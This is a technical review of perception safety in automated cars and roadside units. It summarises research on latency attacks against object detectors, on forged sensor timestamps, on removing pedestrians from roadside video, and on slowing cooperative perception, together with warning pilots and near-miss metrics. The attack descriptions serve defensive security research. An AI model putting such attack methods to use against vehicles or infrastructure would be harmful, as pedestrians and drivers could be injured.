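A missed deadline does not always indicate an attack. One tracker that also corrects for camera movement missed 70% of its deadlines with RT-DETR at the weakest attack level, where its processing time had risen by at most 1%, because the combination was too slow for the computer. Ordinary image noise is unlikely to have the same effect as an attack. In a small check on six images, random noise of the same strength left the number of detections at about 7.5 per frame, while the attack raised it to 10.5.

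The attacks were more effective in crowded scenes. RT-DETR resisted the attack on sparse roads, but in dense scenes it passed the tracker the most false objects of the three detectors. Trackers are therefore easiest to slow down at busy crossings, where late perception does the most harm.

Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model and can alter pixels between the camera and the detector, for example through a compromised camera driver. They did not test the effect on driving, and they left physical versions of the attack to future work.

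### What the simulated cars lacked

The high crash rates in these studies come from cars that keep driving normally while their perception is seconds late. A production car might respond differently. Gu and colleagues point out that if a system stopped the car safely when its results arrived late, the same attack would strand the car instead of causing a collision. Neither the SlowTrack paper nor the Purdue-led study describes such a fallback. Stopping also has risks, but it usually gives people more time to react.

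In the Purdue-led study, emergency braking was switched off in all the surrounding vehicles. This probably made little difference to whether the attacked car hit the vehicle in front in the car-following test. It matters more in mixed traffic, where other drivers often prevent a crash by braking for someone else's mistake. The attacked car would have benefited most from its own emergency brake that did not rely on the slowed camera software. The simulated car located other vehicles through its camera detector alone, whereas many real cars also have radar.

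The SlowTrack simulation added delay but not the false objects that cause it. On the Jetson, SlowTrack also reduced tracking accuracy from 57 to 1 (maximum 100), according to the survey. A real car under this attack would get a list of objects that was wrong as well as late. If false objects in its path reached the planner, the car might brake for them, which could prevent some collisions and cause others. Ma and colleagues designed SlowPerception so that few false objects appear in the final list, which makes the car less likely to brake for them and the attack harder to notice.

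The danger also depends on how long an attack lasts. Chen and colleagues assumed that the delay reached its maximum and stayed there, and every image in their attacked runs was late. A sticker on the lens could delay every image, but a pattern on a billboard could not. If the pattern works from 50 metres away, a car at 50 km/h passes it in 3.6 s, barely longer than it takes to process one slowed image. The attacker would need someone to step into the road during the few seconds that follow.

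All three crash studies also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. Chen and colleagues argue that this is realistic because an attacker can buy or rent the same car and analyse its software, as researchers have done with Tesla's Autopilot. That is plausible for a determined attacker and a single car model, but EVADE's results suggest that the attacker would have to repeat the work for each new model, and regular software updates would keep changing the target.

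### Camera and LiDAR data from different moments

Many automated cars combine camera images with LiDAR scans, which measure distance more precisely. Each image must be paired with a scan from the same moment, so the car's computers synchronise their clocks, stamp each image and scan with its capture time, and match those whose times are closest. If the pairing is wrong, the detector combines an image and a scan from different moments.

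*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) studies the effects of deliberately causing timing mismatches between a car's sensors. The attacker needs access to the car's internal network, for example through the diagnostic port, a flaw in externally reachable software, or a part tampered with before installation. The attacker can then disturb the clocks or pass off old sensor data as new, without altering any images or slowing any computation. Checking the data's age would not reveal the attack either, because the forged capture time is recent.

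A delay of one frame in the LiDAR data reduced the detection score for cars (average precision) by up to 88.5%. Tracking depended more on the camera, and a camera delay of three frames reduced tracking accuracy for cars by 73%. In one example, the LiDAR scan was five frames old and the software reported a pedestrian who had already left the scene. The software may also make the more dangerous error of missing a pedestrian who has stepped into the road since the old scan, even though she is plainly visible in the current camera image.

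As with delayed messages between vehicles, displacement probably explains much of the drop in detection. If the LiDAR scans ten times a second, even parked cars shift by 1.4 metres per frame relative to a sensor moving at 50 km/h. If the box around a 4-metre car is 1.4 metres out of place, its overlap with the true box is only about 48% of their combined area. In KITTI, one of the driving datasets in the study, a car counts as detected only if the overlap is at least 70%. The detector may therefore have found most of the cars and still scored very low.

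For braking, an error of this size is much less serious than one might expect from the 88.5% figure. A car approaching a stationary vehicle with a one-frame-old scan overestimates the gap by 1.4 metres, the same error that 100 ms of ordinary delay would cause. Losing track of a vehicle, as in the camera test, is worse because the car can no longer predict where that vehicle is going.

Shahriar and colleagues also carried out the attack on a test network built from automotive hardware and in simulated drives with Autoware. In some simulations the car hit other road users, and in others it braked for objects that were not there. They cite earlier research in which small accidental timing mismatches made fused perception much less accurate, so a faulty clock could cause the same errors without an attacker. An attacker can choose which sensor to delay and when, but needs access to the car's network,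 whereas a projector attack works from outside the car.

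## When roadside units miss pedestrians and red-light runners

If a roadside unit (RSU) fails to report a pedestrian between vans, an approaching driver may be no worse off than at an intersection without an RSU, because the driver can still look and the car still has its own camera. The failure is worse than having no RSU only if someone has dropped another precaution because of the RSU, such as slowing down at a blind corner.

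### Silence, a false "clear" and a wrong signal

| Result of the miss | Same situation without a roadside system | When the failure is worse than having none |
|---|---|---|
| The RSU sends no warning | The driver or the car's sensors have to find the pedestrian | The driver has come to expect a warning |
| The RSU sends a false all-clear | The driver or the car cannot see past the vans and may slow down | The message leads the driver or the car to keep its speed |
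| The traffic signal acts on the error | The signal runs its fixed timing | Engineers have shortened the fixed timing or removed the push button |

When the RSU sends no warning, the driver has the same view and the same time to brake as before the city installed it. However, some receivers may take the absence of a warning to mean that there is no hazard. If a car's software does this with a red-light camera like Charran and Dubey's, a missed red-light runner has the same effect as a false all-clear.

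A false all-clear can mean the car is going faster when the pedestrian appears. Suppose a careful driver passes the vans at 30 km/h because the vans block the view. The woman steps out 20 metres ahead, the driver takes a second to react and the brakes take 0.15 s to build pressure. Braking at 7 m/s², the car stops after a total of 14.5 metres. If an "intersection clear" message leads the same driver to stay at 50 km/h, the car hits her at 42 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, an average adult's risk of death at that speed is about 3%.

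An automated car can make the same mistake if its planner lets a "clear" message overrule an uncertain detection or justify a higher speed. If the planner only adds the RSU's list to the car's own detections, a missing entry doesn't remove anything the car has detected.

Some signals use roadside detection to give slow walkers more time. On a 14-metre crossing, fixed timing based on a walking speed of 1.07 m/s gives pedestrians 13.1 s. Someone who walks at 0.8 m/s is still 3.5 metres from the far kerb when that time runs out. If the detector misses this person, the signal doesn't extend the time, and the result is the same as without the system. But if engineers had cut the fixed time to 10 s because they counted on the extension, the person would be 6 metres from the kerb.

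The same reasoning applies to the all-red period, when every approach has a red light. A system that predicts a red-light runner can extend the all-red until the car has passed. Suppose the fixed all-red lasts 2 s and a car enters a 20-metre intersection at 50 km/h, 1.5 s after its light turns red. The car takes 1.4 s to cross, so if the system misses it, cross traffic gets a green light 0.9 s before the car clears the intersection. With a fixed all-red of only 1 s, cross traffic would get the green 1.9 s before the car clears.

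Cameras can also replace the push button. If the camera misses a waiting pedestrian, the signal may skip the walk phase, and the pedestrian may eventually cross on red. A working button would have prevented this, so the miss leaves the pedestrian worse off than having no roadside detection.

### How much roadside sensing can add

*CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) simulated three crash tests from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, to estimate how much protection is lost when roadside cameras miss a person. The car drove at 20 to 60 km/h, and 12 cameras were mounted about 7 metres up on lamp posts and traffic lights around an intersection. A collision counted as avoided if a camera detected the person in three consecutive frames early enough for the car to stop.

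| Scenario | Car's own camera | Best roadside cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles | 66% avoided | 100% |
| Cyclist crosses from the right, hidden at first | 33% | 100% |
| Cyclist rides ahead of the car in full view | 100% | 100% |

In the crossing-cyclist test, the car detected the cyclist in only 5% of frames, mostly just before the collision. At 60 km/h, it first detected the cyclist about 1.5 s after the last moment to brake. At least one roadside camera detected the cyclist in 99% of frames. If all these cameras missed the cyclist, a car relying only on its own sensors would be back at 33%.

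Results depended heavily on camera position. Two of the 12 cameras reached 100% in both tests with a hidden road user, and one of them did so in all three tests. Four cameras added nothing in the pedestrian test because they pointed at the incoming roads. An intersection with only those four would have roadside perception but would miss this pedestrian, and any all-clear it sent when she stepped out would be false.

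The simulation allowed only 25 ms for communication and processing. Typical camera, computing and radio delays add up to about 0.2 s, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 metres. The longer delay matters little for cameras that had the person in view for nearly the whole approach, but cameras with a late view could prevent fewer collisions. Gamerdinger and colleagues also assumed that the car brakes at 7.72 m/s² in response to the roadside detection alone. They leave other times of day and environmental conditions to future work.

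*Development of a Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Taherpour and colleagues, 2025) describes a small physical demonstration of the same effect. In the first two runs, large boxes hid a dummy on a movable platform from the University of Maryland's automated research car, but a camera on a pole could see it. With the roadside messages, the car stopped before the dummy. With the messages switched off, it detected the dummy too late and hit it. In a third run, the dummy stood in plain view and the car stopped without roadside help. Because each case was demonstrated only once, the test shows that such a system can prevent a collision but not how often it would.

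A warning also has to reach the cars that need it. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real city traffic to measure how long road users stay hidden from each other, giving more weight to those who are close and approaching fast. Sharing detections between vehicles reduced this risk substantially only when 75 to 90% of vehicles were connected. When unconnected vehicles could also receive warnings, having 25% of vehicles connected reduced the risk more than having 75% connected did when only connected vehicles received them.

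The measure assumes a road user poses no danger once the other party can perceive them, so it describes exposure rather than crashes. It still suggests that cheap receivers could extend the benefit of an RSU to many more cars, though those cars would also receive any false all-clear it sent.

### The miss rate at which a system does harm

The comparison with having no roadside system can be put as a formula. Let n be the share of dangerous encounters that end without a collision when there is no roadside system. Let w be the share when the system works, and r the share when it misses the person. If it misses a share q of the people in danger, it does more harm than good when

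q > (w − n) / (w − r)

If drivers and cars behave as they would without the system, r equals n and no miss rate can make the system harmful. If they rely on it, r is lower than n. The table takes w and n from the CarlaNCAP results, although those results describe an automated car, and assumes two levels of reliance.

| Scenario | Miss rate that cancels the benefit if reliance halves the chance of avoiding a collision | If reliance removes it completely |
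|---|---|---|
| Hidden cyclist | 80% | 67% |
| Hidden pedestrian | 51% | 34% |
| Cyclist in full view | Any | Any |

Even a mediocre system does more good than harm at a blind corner. Where drivers can already see everyone, it adds no benefit, so relying on it at all makes the intersection more dangerous. A city that installs the same equipment everywhere will therefore get very different results at different intersections.

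The miss rate in the formula refers to people, not video frames. A detector that misses 16% of pedestrians in each frame could still warn almost everyone if it misses different people in different frames, but it could fail to warn nearly 16% of people if it keeps missing the same ones.

### Accuracy and delay in practice

Yang and colleagues tested their detector on real roads using a camera, LiDAR, and both together. Precision is the share of reported objects that exist.

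| Sensors | Pedestrian precision | Pedestrian recall | Vehicle recall | Error in pedestrian's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.92 | Not applicable |
| LiDAR | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.68 m |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.41 m |

Averaged over all the test scenes, the detector with both sensors still missed one pedestrian in ten per frame, twice the rate for vehicles. The report presents the detector as the local perception layer for either a car or a roadside installation, so these figures are only a rough guide to how a fixed camera on a pole would perform. Yang and colleagues leave measuring the communication delay to a later deployment.

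Wei and colleagues tested their system on recorded intersection data and measured a recall of over 90% for vulnerable road users under heavy occlusion. They also found that a LiDAR mounted at 1.5 metres had 15% better pedestrian recall than one in the usual overhead position. A low sensor probably gets more laser points on a person's body, but passing vehicles can block it more easily, and dirt and vandalism are more likely at that height.

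Dirt on a LiDAR sensor affects the detection of pedestrians more than the detection of cars. *Investigation of Emerging Sensing and AI/ML Technologies* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a failing sensor by removing some of the laser beams from recorded LiDAR scans. Pedestrian and cyclist detection held up until about 20% of the beams were gone and then fell quickly, while vehicle detection remained fairly stable even after severe losses. Losing adjacent beams, as happens when mud or ice covers part of the sensor, reduced detection much more than losing the same number of scattered beams.

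A partly dirty sensor can therefore keep detecting every car while it misses pedestrians on the crossing. An operator who checks only vehicle counts would not notice. Li and colleagues suggest 20% as a threshold for maintenance, but the experiments used data from sensors mounted on cars, so the figure may differ for a roadside LiDAR.

Detecting a red-light runner also requires a prediction, because a car that will run the light looks much like one that is about to brake. *Infrastructure-Based LiDAR Collision Detection Using Trajectory Prediction and Geometric Intersection Analysis* (Al-Shimaysawee, Al-Dabbagh and Jabbar, 2026) tested a roadside LiDAR system on 50 simulated crashes, mostly between two vehicles at intersections with traffic lights. The software assumes everyone keeps their current speed and direction.

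| How far ahead the software predicts | Recall (crashes with a warning) | Precision (warnings followed by a crash) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 2 s | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 3 s | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Ordinary braking probably explains much of the drop in precision. A driver who brakes gently, at 3 m/s², from 50 km/h needs 32 metres to stop. At that speed, a car 2 s from the conflict point is 28 metres away, so most drivers who intend to stop have already begun to slow down. At 3 s, the distance is 42 metres, and many drivers who intend to stop have not yet begun to brake, so they still look like red-light runners.

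With the 2-second setting, the system gave 17 false warnings in about 250 seconds of recordings, or about 245 an hour. Ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer, because these recordings lead up to crashes. But crashes are so rare that nearly all warnings at a real intersection would still be false.

Processing took 97.4 ms on average, just under the 100 ms between LiDAR scans, so the system has almost no spare time for a busy scene. The 97.4 ms does not include radio transmission or the driver's reaction time.

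### Warnings in New York and Tampa

Two American pilot projects tested roadside warnings in ordinary traffic. New York City equipped 3,000 vehicles, mostly from city fleets, and installed 470 RSUs. *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Phase 3* (Talas, Opie and colleagues, 2021) compared drivers who heard the warnings with drivers whose devices recorded the warnings without sounding them.

Drivers committed 152 fewer likely red-light violations per 1,000 warnings when they heard the warnings (95% confidence interval 88 to 216). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program* (2024) reports the effect as a 41% reduction in red-light running. If both figures describe the same comparison, about 370 of every 1,000 drivers failed to stop without the warning and about 220 failed to stop with it.

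The measure is crude. The pilot blurred its location data to protect privacy, so Talas and colleagues could not tell whether a car had crossed the line on red. They counted a likely violation whenever the car did not stop completely after the warning, which would include a driver who slowed down and rolled through on a new green. The period before the warnings began also lasted only one month and had few events.

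These warnings used the signal's broadcasts and the equipped car's position, rather than cameras, to alert drivers who were about to run a red light. To protect everyone else, New York used messages between vehicles, which increased the time to collision in the most critical encounters by about 3 s, though only 29 events were close enough to analyse. Older cars without a radio can't send these messages, so protecting people from red-light runners in those cars requires a roadside sensor.

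In the New York pilot, a problem with security certificates, which let receivers verify a message's sender, interrupted the signal broadcasts early in the evaluation. The pilot recorded no valid red-light warnings from January to March 2021, and broadcasts resumed only in late April, after changes to the signal controllers' software. The outage had little effect on drivers because devices were still recording warnings without sounding them. A few months later, the same outage would have left drivers without red-light warnings at intersections where they were used to getting them.

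The evidence for pedestrian warnings is weaker. For New York's warning about people on crossings, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *NYC Connected Vehicle Pilot Found That 83 Percent of Participants Felt Safer* (2022) cites only a positive result from simulation. Tampa had planned to locate pedestrians through their phones. According to ITS Digest's *Keeping the Green Wave Going*, the project switched to tracking people on the crossing with a roadside LiDAR because the phones' positions were not precise or timely enough.

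Missed alerts are harder to count than false ones. New York's logs held 189,374 events, each of which began with a warning or some other trigger. An undetected pedestrian triggers no event, so such a log has no record of them. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2021), Tampa's evaluators tried to estimate both missed and false alerts with algorithms that imitated the warning software. They had no video from inside the vehicles. An algorithm that uses the system's own data can find cases where the software failed to give a warning it should have given, but it cannot find a pedestrian who is missing from that data.

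The pilots also provide little information about crashes. New York's privacy rules prevented evaluators from linking crash records to equipped vehicles, and the pandemic changed traffic at the same time. There is evidence that drivers respond to red-light warnings, but not yet that the warnings prevent injuries.

### Do drivers rely on the warnings?

In New York's surveys, 38% of drivers said the alerts helped them drive more safely, and 30% said the alerts affected how they drove. The most common complaints were too many alerts (46%), distraction (45%) and false alerts (40%). If the other 70% did not change how they drive, few drivers can depend on the system, so a missed warning would add little to their risk, but a correct one would not help them much either.

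Tampa's results are similar. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2022) reports that about half of the drivers who had received pedestrian warnings found them helpful in avoiding collisions. For warnings about a vehicle ahead, the share was 39 to 49%, and most of those drivers had also received unnecessary ones. In survey results presented by Novosad, about 35% of drivers with pedestrian warnings and 45% of those with red-light warnings said they had received unnecessary ones. These groups were very small, and the percentages are consistent with 17 and 11 people, respectively.

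Developers can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold for a warning, but the system then misses more people. Drivers also trust a quieter, more accurate system more easily, so they are likely to be less watchful when it does miss someone. The surveys covered warnings that drivers had received, so they do not show how drivers behave when an expected warning does not come.

The clearest sign of reliance comes from a New York test of a phone app that told 24 pedestrians with vision disabilities the layout of an intersection and the state of the pedestrian signal. The app's main problems were wrong positions, slow responses and wrong orientation, yet 83% of participants felt safer with it and 96% felt they had enough time to cross. A person who cannot see the signal has few ways to notice wrong information, so a false "walk" message could be much more dangerous than no app at all.

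Researchers accompanied the participants in these tests. To find out how much people rely on such a system in daily use, a study would have to follow them for months and record what they do when it fails.

### Removing pedestrians from the video

An intruder can deliberately make a perception system miss pedestrians. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an attack in which software alters the video so that pedestrians no longer appear in it. The research team, mostly at Clemson University, used recordings from an intersection on the South Carolina Connected Vehicle Testbed.

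The attack requires unauthorised access to the roadside computer, or to the video stream before it reaches the detector, so a passer-by with only a sticker or projector could not carry it out. Unlike most latency attacks on cars, it does not depend on knowing which detector the system runs.

The team took one frame every two seconds from 28 videos, which gave 191 frames, and ran the test at two image resolutions.

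| Detector | Reduction in pedestrian detections | Frames in which every detected pedestrian disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO26, lower resolution | 97.59% | 94.48% |
| YOLO26, higher resolution | 91.21% | 88.96% |
| Faster R-CNN | About 87% | 71 to 75% |

Faster R-CNN often detected people who were not there, and these false detections tended to remain after the attack. Its lower figures are therefore weak evidence of how well real pedestrians would have remained visible. The success rates for whole frames also exclude frames that the software could not alter.

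The attack took 0.074 to 0.172 s per frame on average, on a data-centre graphics card far more powerful than the small computers common at the roadside. Even the fastest setting handles only about 13 frames a second, so with a camera that delivers 30, the altered video would have to run late or at a lower frame rate. Three publicly available tools for detecting manipulated images did little better than chance, although none had been trained on this kind of tampering.

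The study did not test vehicles, radio messages or crashes. Its example of an RSU telling vehicles that the intersection is clear only illustrates what the attack could lead to. Whether an RSU would send that message depends on its software, since one that reports only the objects it detects would leave the pedestrian out. Sending nothing or reporting a fault is safer than sending "clear" without good grounds, but the RSU won't do either automatically unless it detects that its video is false.

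Frames taken two seconds apart also do not show whether a person stays hidden long enough for the tracker to drop them. Pedestrians were still detected in about one frame in 18. If those detections are scattered, a tracker that needs several in a row would rarely confirm anyone. If they cluster on particular people or moments, some pedestrians would stay on the tracker's list. All the recordings were made in daylight.

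Hasan and colleagues compare images with and without the attack, but the danger to a pedestrian also depends on the approaching car. The attack changes the RSU's video but not the car's own camera, so a car with working emergency braking can still stop for a pedestrian in plain view. If the pedestrian is behind a van, losing the roadside camera leaves the car with only its own limited view, and a false all-clear could increase the danger.

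### Delay through shared messages

An attack on cooperative perception can also delay a car's use of its own sensor data. In *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controls one connected vehicle and sends manipulated data to another. The receiving car combines this data with its own LiDAR data and takes much longer to detect objects. The researchers measured the processing time of four cooperative-perception algorithms on three graphics cards. The table compares the oldest card (an RTX 2080 Super) with the newest (an RTX 4090).

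| Algorithm | Older card, normal | Older card, under attack | Newer card, normal | Newer card, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.04 s | 2.98 s | 0.02 s | 1.29 s |
| CoAlign | 0.05 s | 4.08 s | 0.02 s | 1.73 s |
| V2VAM | 0.04 s | 1.01 s | 0.02 s | 0.48 s |
| Where2comm | 0.05 s | 2.25 s | 0.03 s | 1.04 s |

Even the shortest delay under attack, 0.48 s, is too long for the 20-metre example, in which a car at 50 km/h must begin braking within 0.45 s to stop in time. The paper's headline result, more than 3 s per frame with a 100% success rate, applies only to CoAlign on the older card. The paper counts an attack as successful if processing takes more than 1.5 s. By that standard, the attack on V2VAM succeeded in 15% of frames on the older card and in none on the newer one.

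Jamming the radio would do less harm than CP-FREEZER. The car would lose the shared data and fall back on its own sensors, which have a shorter range but still give it a current list of objects. Under CP-FREEZER, the car's own data goes through the same slowed computation as the shared data, so the car can miss even a pedestrian directly in front of it. The car is then worse off than one with no radio, unless it also runs a separate detector on its own data.

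Limiting the number of possible objects the software processes reduced the delay but did not remove it. The pipeline still took up to about 20 times as long as normal, which would be about 0.4 s for AttFusion on the newer card. A defence that checks shared data for false objects made the delay nearly ten times longer because it repeatedly runs the slowed computation.

The attacker needs full knowledge of the receiving car's software, and the attack works on systems that exchange intermediate neural-network data. The standard messages that RSUs broadcast contain finished lists of objects, so the attack does not directly apply to them. An RSU that exchanged neural-network data with cars could be a target or, if someone took control of it, a source of the attack. The tests replayed simulated traffic on a car's computer without any driving, so they measured delay but not collisions.

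### Access to roadside equipment

Both attacks begin with control of a device that others trust. Roadside computers are more exposed than most because they stand unattended in public for years and connect to a network. Hasan and colleagues expect intruders because these fixed devices are widely deployed, though they do not report a break-in at an actual RSU.

Security certificates let a car check that a message comes from a genuine RSU and that nobody has changed it on the way. They don't protect against an intruder who alters the video before detection, because the RSU signs its wrong output like any other message and the car's check succeeds. A valid signature therefore doesn't show who certified the roadside equipment or what the certification tests covered.

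A compromised RSU can also put more people at risk than an attack on a single car. It can mislead every connected vehicle that passes until someone notices, which could be thousands in a day at a busy intersection, whereas a projector aimed at one car affects that car for a few seconds.

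## Measuring near misses, and what bad perception does to the measurement

A single intersection has too few crashes for engineers to tell whether a roadside system works. Suppose drivers hit a pedestrian there once every two years on average, and a new system halves that rate. Over four years, the city would expect one crash instead of two. But even if the system had no effect, the city would have a 41% chance of seeing one crash or none in that time. Engineers therefore count near misses, which happen often enough to show a change within weeks or months. The count usually comes from cameras and software like those that produce the warnings, so the same failures can affect it.

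### Three measures of a near miss

The most common measure is time to collision (TTC), which warning and braking systems also use:

TTC = gap / closing speed

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it:

PET = arrival time of the second − departure time of the first

Required deceleration is the gentlest constant braking that would still prevent the collision. Islam and Das (2026), in *HERMES*, describe it as a more direct measure of how hard a driver has to react:

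required deceleration = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) is 20 metres from the path of a woman crossing at a crosswalk at 1.4 m/s. She will enter the 1.8-metre strip in front of the car after 1.0 s and leave it after 2.29 s. At its present speed, the car would reach her path after 2.0 s and hit her. The driver starts braking at 3 m/s² after 0.5 s.

| Time | Gap | Car's speed | TTC | Required deceleration |
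|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2.0 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 0.5 s (braking begins) | 15 m | 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 1.15 s | 9.1 m | 8.0 m/s | 1.1 s | 3.5 m/s² |
| 2.78 s | 0 m | 3.2 m/s | None | None |

After 1.15 s, the car has slowed enough that it would arrive after she has left the strip, so the two are no longer on a collision course. The lowest TTC is 1.1 s. The car reaches her line 0.49 s after she leaves the strip, so the PET is about 0.5 s.

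Engineers usually treat a TTC below 1.5 s as a serious near miss between two vehicles. Anowar gives 2.5 s for a vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist. A common threshold for required deceleration is about 3.4 m/s². PET thresholds range from 1 s to 6 s. The example is a near miss by any of these thresholds.

The number of near misses counted depends largely on the threshold. *Modelling the Relationship Between Post Encroachment Time and Signal Timings* (2022) analysed drone recordings in which 717 pairs of vehicles had a PET under 1 s and 7,345 had one under 5 s. According to *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025), researchers have set thresholds by engineering judgement, by percentiles of the observed values and by statistical methods. Two studies that report "near misses per day" may therefore be counting quite different events.

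Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, point out that PET is known only after an encounter ends, so it can't trigger a warning for it. TTC is available in time, but it assumes constant speed. In the example, it keeps falling for 0.65 s after the driver has begun to brake, so a warning at 1.2 s would go to someone who is already reacting. Salah and colleagues also cite research in which the simple one-dimensional TTC differed by roughly 20% from one calculated with the vehicles' full outlines and motion, even for values below 1.5 s.

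### From near misses to expected crashes

*Physical models of traffic safety at crossings* (2023) uses the simplest conversion from near misses to crashes, multiplying the probability of a near miss by a constant between one in a thousand and one in a million. For a crossing with ten near misses a day, the result could be anywhere from 3.7 crashes a year to one crash in about 270 years. The constant is useful only if someone has calibrated it against crash records from similar sites.

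Extreme value models avoid crash records altogether. They treat a crash as the far end of the same distribution that produces the near misses, the point where TTC reaches zero. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes a common version. The analyst takes every encounter with a TTC below a threshold T, fits a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to how far each one falls below T, and extends the curve to zero:

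expected crashes = N · (1 + ξ·T/σ)^(−1/ξ)

N is the number of near misses, σ describes how widely they spread below the threshold, and ξ describes how quickly the most severe ones become rare. With 1,000 near misses a year below 1.5 s, σ = 0.3 s and ξ = −0.1, the formula gives about one crash a year. If ξ is −0.15, it gives one every ten years, and at −0.2 it gives none. Small errors in the fit can therefore change the estimate tenfold or more.

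The method can still work well. Anowar cites a model that estimated 40.57 pedestrian crashes at nine intersections in Dhaka, where 36 had occurred, a difference well within what chance alone would produce. But these are totals for all nine sites, so an estimate that is too high at one intersection can cancel one that is too low at another.

### Do near misses predict crashes?

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two conditions for using near misses in place of crashes. Near misses and crashes should have similar causes, and places with more near misses should also have more crashes.

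Their own study, led by Google Research, tests the second condition with data on hard braking by drivers who use Google's in-car navigation. It covers about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many stretches as recorded crashes did. Stretches with more hard braking also had more police-reported crashes after adjustment for road type, lanes and ramps.

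The link was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the logarithm is the natural one, ten times as much hard braking goes with 70% more crashes in Virginia but only 5% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but with so many stretches of road even a very weak link would be. Li and colleagues suggest that traffic, road design and driving habits explain the difference. They also compared recent braking data with up to ten years of crashes, so the link can reflect only conditions that stay stable over time.

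*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study that compared hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight intersections with traffic lights. The two were strongly correlated, especially when the braking happened more than 400 feet (120 metres) before the stop line. Eight intersections is a small sample, and hard braking should predict rear-end crashes better than any other type, because a driver who brakes hard may be hit from behind.

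Hard braking is a poor measure of missed pedestrians, because a driver or car that has not detected someone does not brake for them. The Uber car in Tempe hardly slowed before the impact. If a car repeatedly passed close to pedestrians it had not detected, its braking record would show no problem, but an outside observer measuring TTC or PET would record each pass. The research supports using near misses to rank places by risk, but gives much weaker support for using them to predict how many pedestrians drivers will hit at one crossing.

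### How missed and false detections change the count

As with New York's event logs, a near miss goes unrecorded if the detector misses the pedestrian for the whole encounter. Suppose a crossing has 100 near misses a month between cars and pedestrians, and the camera completely misses 16% of the pedestrians. The record contains 84. If the camera deteriorates until it misses 40%, the count drops to 60, and the city may conclude that the crossing has become safer. An object-removal attack could reduce the count to almost zero.

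The loss of near misses is probably largest among the encounters that matter most. Salah and colleagues note that broken tracks and brief missed detections tend to cluster where two road users are negotiating who goes first. A pipeline can therefore score well on a standard detection test and still fail to record many near misses.

Perception errors can also add false near misses to the data. *Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Object Detection and Tracking Methods for Transportation Applications* (Liu, 2026) compared time-to-collision (TTC) from automatic tracking with TTC from reference tracks. With an in-car camera, all three methods produced many more encounters with a short TTC than there really were. With a roadside camera in crowded traffic, post-encroachment time (PET) was more accurate than TTC, but both differed widely from the reference.

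PET probably did better because it needs only two times recorded at one spot, whereas TTC also needs a speed, which the software calculates from small changes in position. In *Beyond Lanes* (2026), automatic tracks matched manual ones well, with an average error of 0.225 metres along the road. If that error appeared within the 133 ms over which Turkcan's tracker measures speed, the speed would be wrong by 1.7 m/s. For a car 15 metres away at 10 m/s, the calculated TTC could then be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.8 s, a range that includes the usual threshold. Smoothing over more frames reduces the error but takes longer.

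Anowar cites a system in which adding radar to a camera cut the number of critical TTC events by up to 67%. Adding a sensor doesn't make traffic safer, so most of the events that disappeared were probably false. In that case, the camera alone had reported up to about three times as many events as it should have. Because missed pedestrians lower the count and noisy tracks raise it, a plausible total is weak evidence that a system works.

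Evaluations that rely on the system's own data, as in Tampa, can't reveal pedestrians the system missed. Islam and Das trained a network that detects 95.7% of the near-miss sequences at one intersection with a 5% false-alarm rate. They used formulas to decide which recorded trajectories counted as near misses, so they recommend checking the results against near misses that experts have confirmed.

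### How old data change the count

Suppose a roadside computer has current positions for pedestrians, but its positions for cars are 0.3 s old. A car that is 20 metres from a pedestrian and closing at 10 m/s appears to be 23 metres away, so a true TTC of 2.0 s reads as 2.3 s. At constant speed, the reading is too long by the age of the data. With a threshold of 1.5 s, the system counts only encounters with a true TTC below 1.2 s.

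If the true values were spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 s, the count would fall by 20%. But severe near misses are rarer than mild ones, so more of the values lie close to the threshold and the count falls further. In the earlier example of 1,000 near misses with the first curve, 349 remain, a drop of 65%. The estimated number of crashes falls from about one a year to about one in ten years, although nothing at the intersection has changed.

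This bias arises when one position is older than the other. If both are equally old, the gap between them is correct for the moment of capture, and a record analysed later contains the right minimum TTC. But a live warning would still come late, and the record would give the wrong TTC for the moment a driver began to brake.

A constant delay doesn't change PET, because it shifts both times equally. But a latency attack can change the delay during an encounter. If the delay rises from 0.1 s to 1.0 s between the woman leaving the strip and the car arriving, software that uses arrival times records a PET of 1.4 s instead of 0.5 s. Using capture times avoids this error unless someone has forged them. If the pipeline takes 3.2 s per frame, as in the attack on Pix2seq, the whole 2.8-second encounter can fall between two processed frames.

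### Independent measurement

A second sensor is most useful if it fails under different conditions from the first. Salah and colleagues prefer LiDAR for continuous monitoring because darkness and glare hardly affect it, although heavy rain, fog and snow do affect it. The second sensor also needs its own computer, clock and storage to help against tampering, because otherwise an intruder in the roadside cabinet can alter both records.

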